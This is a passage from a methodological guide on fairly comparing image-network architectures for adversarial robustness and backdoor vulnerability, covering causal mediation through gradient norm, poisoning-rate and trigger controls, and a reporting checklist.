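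This ratio should be used to describe the networks, not to match them. It estimates how easy each image is to attack, so two networks with equal ratios on every image would be equally robust to small attacks almost by definition. Cinelli and colleagues also warn against adjusting for a consequence of a mediator, because this partly adjusts for the mediator itself. Matching networks by how much one attack step raises the loss would be an example.

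Training both architectures to a common gradient norm gives stronger evidence about the mechanism. Ideally, researchers train A and B at several target norms and plot robust accuracy against gradient norm for both. Adam and colleagues reported both the target norm and the norm their networks reached. Reporting both matters here because a penalty may work better on one architecture than on the other. If the target is 5.0 and A reaches 5.5 while B reaches 5.0, some of the difference in robustness may come from A's missed target.

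The vertical gap between the two curves at a given gradient norm is called the controlled direct effect of architecture, which is the effect architecture has when the mediator, gradient norm, is fixed at that value. A gap of zero would show no such effect at that norm, but it would not show that the architectures are equally robust after ordinary training, where their norms differ.

### What mediation analysis assumes

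Mediation analysis tries to divide the total effect into a part that passes through the gradient and a part that does not. In the notation of Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, Y(A, M(B)) is the robust accuracy that architecture A would have with B's gradient norm. For the 86-million-parameter networks in the invented example:

- indirect effect = Y(A, M(B)) − Y(A, M(A)) = 51 − 48 = 3 points
- direct effect = Y(B, M(B)) − Y(A, M(B)) = 52 − 51 = 1 point

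The direct and indirect effects add up to the total of 4 points, but the split can be different if the calculation starts from B. If B scored 50% after training that raised its gradient norm to A's, the indirect effect would be 52 − 50 = 2 points and the direct effect 50 − 48 = 2 points. A total effect of zero would not rule out mediation, because a layout could lower the gradient norm and also harm robustness in some other way that cancelled the benefit.

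Researchers often estimate the indirect effect without setting the mediator. Suppose A's average gradient norm is 8 and B's is 5, and that among runs of the same architecture, each unit of norm goes with a loss of one point of robust accuracy. Multiplying 3 by 1 gives an indirect effect of 3 points. Imai and colleagues prove that this product is valid for a linear model under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

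- Given the recorded settings, nothing else influences both the choice of architecture and either the gradient norm or robustness.
- Among runs with the same architecture and settings, the gradient norm is as good as randomly assigned.

An experimenter can satisfy the first condition by training both architectures under the same range of settings. The second is much harder to defend, because runs with lower gradient norms may have had more regularisation or stopped earlier, and either could change robustness other than through the norm. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026), this problem is often the main threat to mediation analysis even in randomised trials, because randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator.

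Recording the other causes helps only if architecture does not affect them. Suppose researchers stop each run when its validation accuracy peaks, and B peaks later than A. Stopping time then depends on architecture and affects both the gradient norm and robustness. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) cites a proof that direct and indirect effects cannot be recovered here without further assumptions, even if researchers record every stopping time. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) notes that estimating the controlled direct effect requires a weaker assumption, which allows for recorded variables that architecture affects, such as stopping time.

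If experimenters set the gradient norm themselves, they don't need to treat it as random, but they do need other assumptions. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, describe a parallel design with two experiments. One varies only the treatment (here, architecture), and the other varies both the treatment and the mediator (here, gradient norm). The design requires consistency, meaning that a given value of the mediator has the same effect whether it arose naturally or the experimenter imposed it. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls a similar condition the "manipulation exclusion restriction".

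Gradient penalties probably violate consistency to some extent. In the experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the penalty reduced the loss's curvature as well as its slope. An extra set of runs would help to detect such side effects. In these runs, A is trained with a penalty whose target is its own natural norm of 8, so that the norm stays the same. If robust accuracy still rises from 48% to 49%, the penalty does something besides changing the norm, and perhaps one of the three points attributed to gradients comes from that side effect. An unchanged score would be reassuring but not conclusive, because side effects may appear only when the penalty lowers the norm.

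The parallel design also assumes that the treatment and the mediator do not interact, so lowering the norm from 8 to 5 would have to help A and B equally. This assumption fails in the invented example, where the change adds 3 points to A and 2 to B. Plotting both architectures at several norms can reveal an interaction on average, but parallel curves do not prove that there is none, because the assumption has to hold for every individual unit.

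Because images differ, it is also not enough to show separately that B lowers the gradient norm and that lower norms improve robustness. Suppose both networks misclassify the same half of the test images even without an attack. On these images, B's norm is 3 units lower than A's, which doesn't affect robust accuracy. On the other half, B's norm is 1 unit higher, and each extra unit lowers robust accuracy by 5 points. Averaged over all the images, B lowers the norm by 1 unit, and lowering the norm by 1 unit adds 2.5 points. Multiplying these averages suggests that B gains 2.5 points through its effect on the norm, but it actually loses 2.5 points.

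Researchers can train a fresh network of each architecture and test both on the same image, so they can observe the total effect on each image directly, at least for a given pair of training runs. This is harder with human subjects, because a person who has received one treatment may respond differently to the next. Even with networks, researchers cannot observe the indirect effect on each image, because a gradient penalty controls the average gradient norm and does not give A the norm that B has at that image.

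Since some of these assumptions cannot be tested, Imai and colleagues regard sensitivity analysis as essential, which measures how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. In the regression version of the example, suppose all the variation in norm within each architecture came from an unrecorded difference in regularisation. If that regularisation added one point of robustness by other means for each unit it lowered the norm, it would account for the whole estimated indirect effect. The estimate is weak evidence of mediation because such a modest influence could erase it.

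### Additional controls for backdoors

A backdoor comparison needs the same controls for size, tuning and repeated runs, plus additional controls for the poisoned data. The simplest way to equalise the poisoning rate is to train both architectures on the same poisoned files. This also equalises the number of poisoned images, which can matter more than the rate. A 1% rate means 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 but about 12,800 in ImageNet, so attacks at the same rate on different datasets are not equivalent.

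The trigger should cover the same share of the image for both networks. A 3×3-pixel patch covers 0.9% of a 32×32 image but only 0.02% of a 224×224 one. If researchers enlarge the images for one architecture, they should add the trigger first, so that it grows with the image to 21×21 pixels. In a transformer with 16×16 patches, this trigger touches between four and nine patches, depending on its position. Testing several positions would show whether the result depends on how the trigger lines up with the patch grid. Varying the trigger size would also be useful, because the success rate on ResNet-152 rose sharply when Abad and colleagues enlarged the trigger slightly.

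Both architectures should also fit the clean data equally well. Researchers can record clean accuracy and attack success after every epoch, plot one against the other, and compare the architectures at equal clean accuracy and at the end of training. Comparing at equal clean accuracy has the usual weakness of matching on a result of training, but it shows whether a low attack success rate merely reflects slow learning. Both networks should start from comparable pre-training with the same parts frozen, or researchers should train both from random weights.

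Testing at a single poisoning rate can hide or exaggerate a difference between architectures. Suppose that at a rate of 1%, the attack succeeds on 98% of triggered images for both architectures, but at 0.1% it succeeds on 5% for A and 60% for B. Testing only the higher rate would make them look equally vulnerable. Testing several rates, spaced by factors of two or three, shows how much poisoned data each architecture tolerates. Near the rate where the attack begins to work, researchers should report every run, because an average success rate of 50% may mean that the backdoor worked perfectly in half the runs and not at all in the rest. They should exclude images of the target class from the success rate and measure the success rate on an unpoisoned network as a baseline.

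### Reporting checklist

- The question: choosing a network, estimating the total effect of architecture, or finding the mechanism.
- Parameter count, computation for training and for use, and measured speed, with the hardware named.
- Results at several sizes, and how the researchers changed each network's shape to reach them.
- Results with a shared recipe and with separate tuning, including the number of settings tried for each architecture.
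- Pre-training data, image resolution, preprocessing and augmentation.
- Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate on the same test images.
- Every attack, norm and budget, with the results of the checks for gradient masking.
- The number of training runs, the spread between them, and any runs that collapsed.
- Which gradient the researchers measured, in which norm and on which images, and its ratio to the margin.
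- For mediation claims, how the gradient norm was set or adjusted for, the assumptions, and a sensitivity analysis.
- For backdoors, the number and share of poisoned images, the trigger's size and position, which weights were trainable, and results at several poisoning rates.
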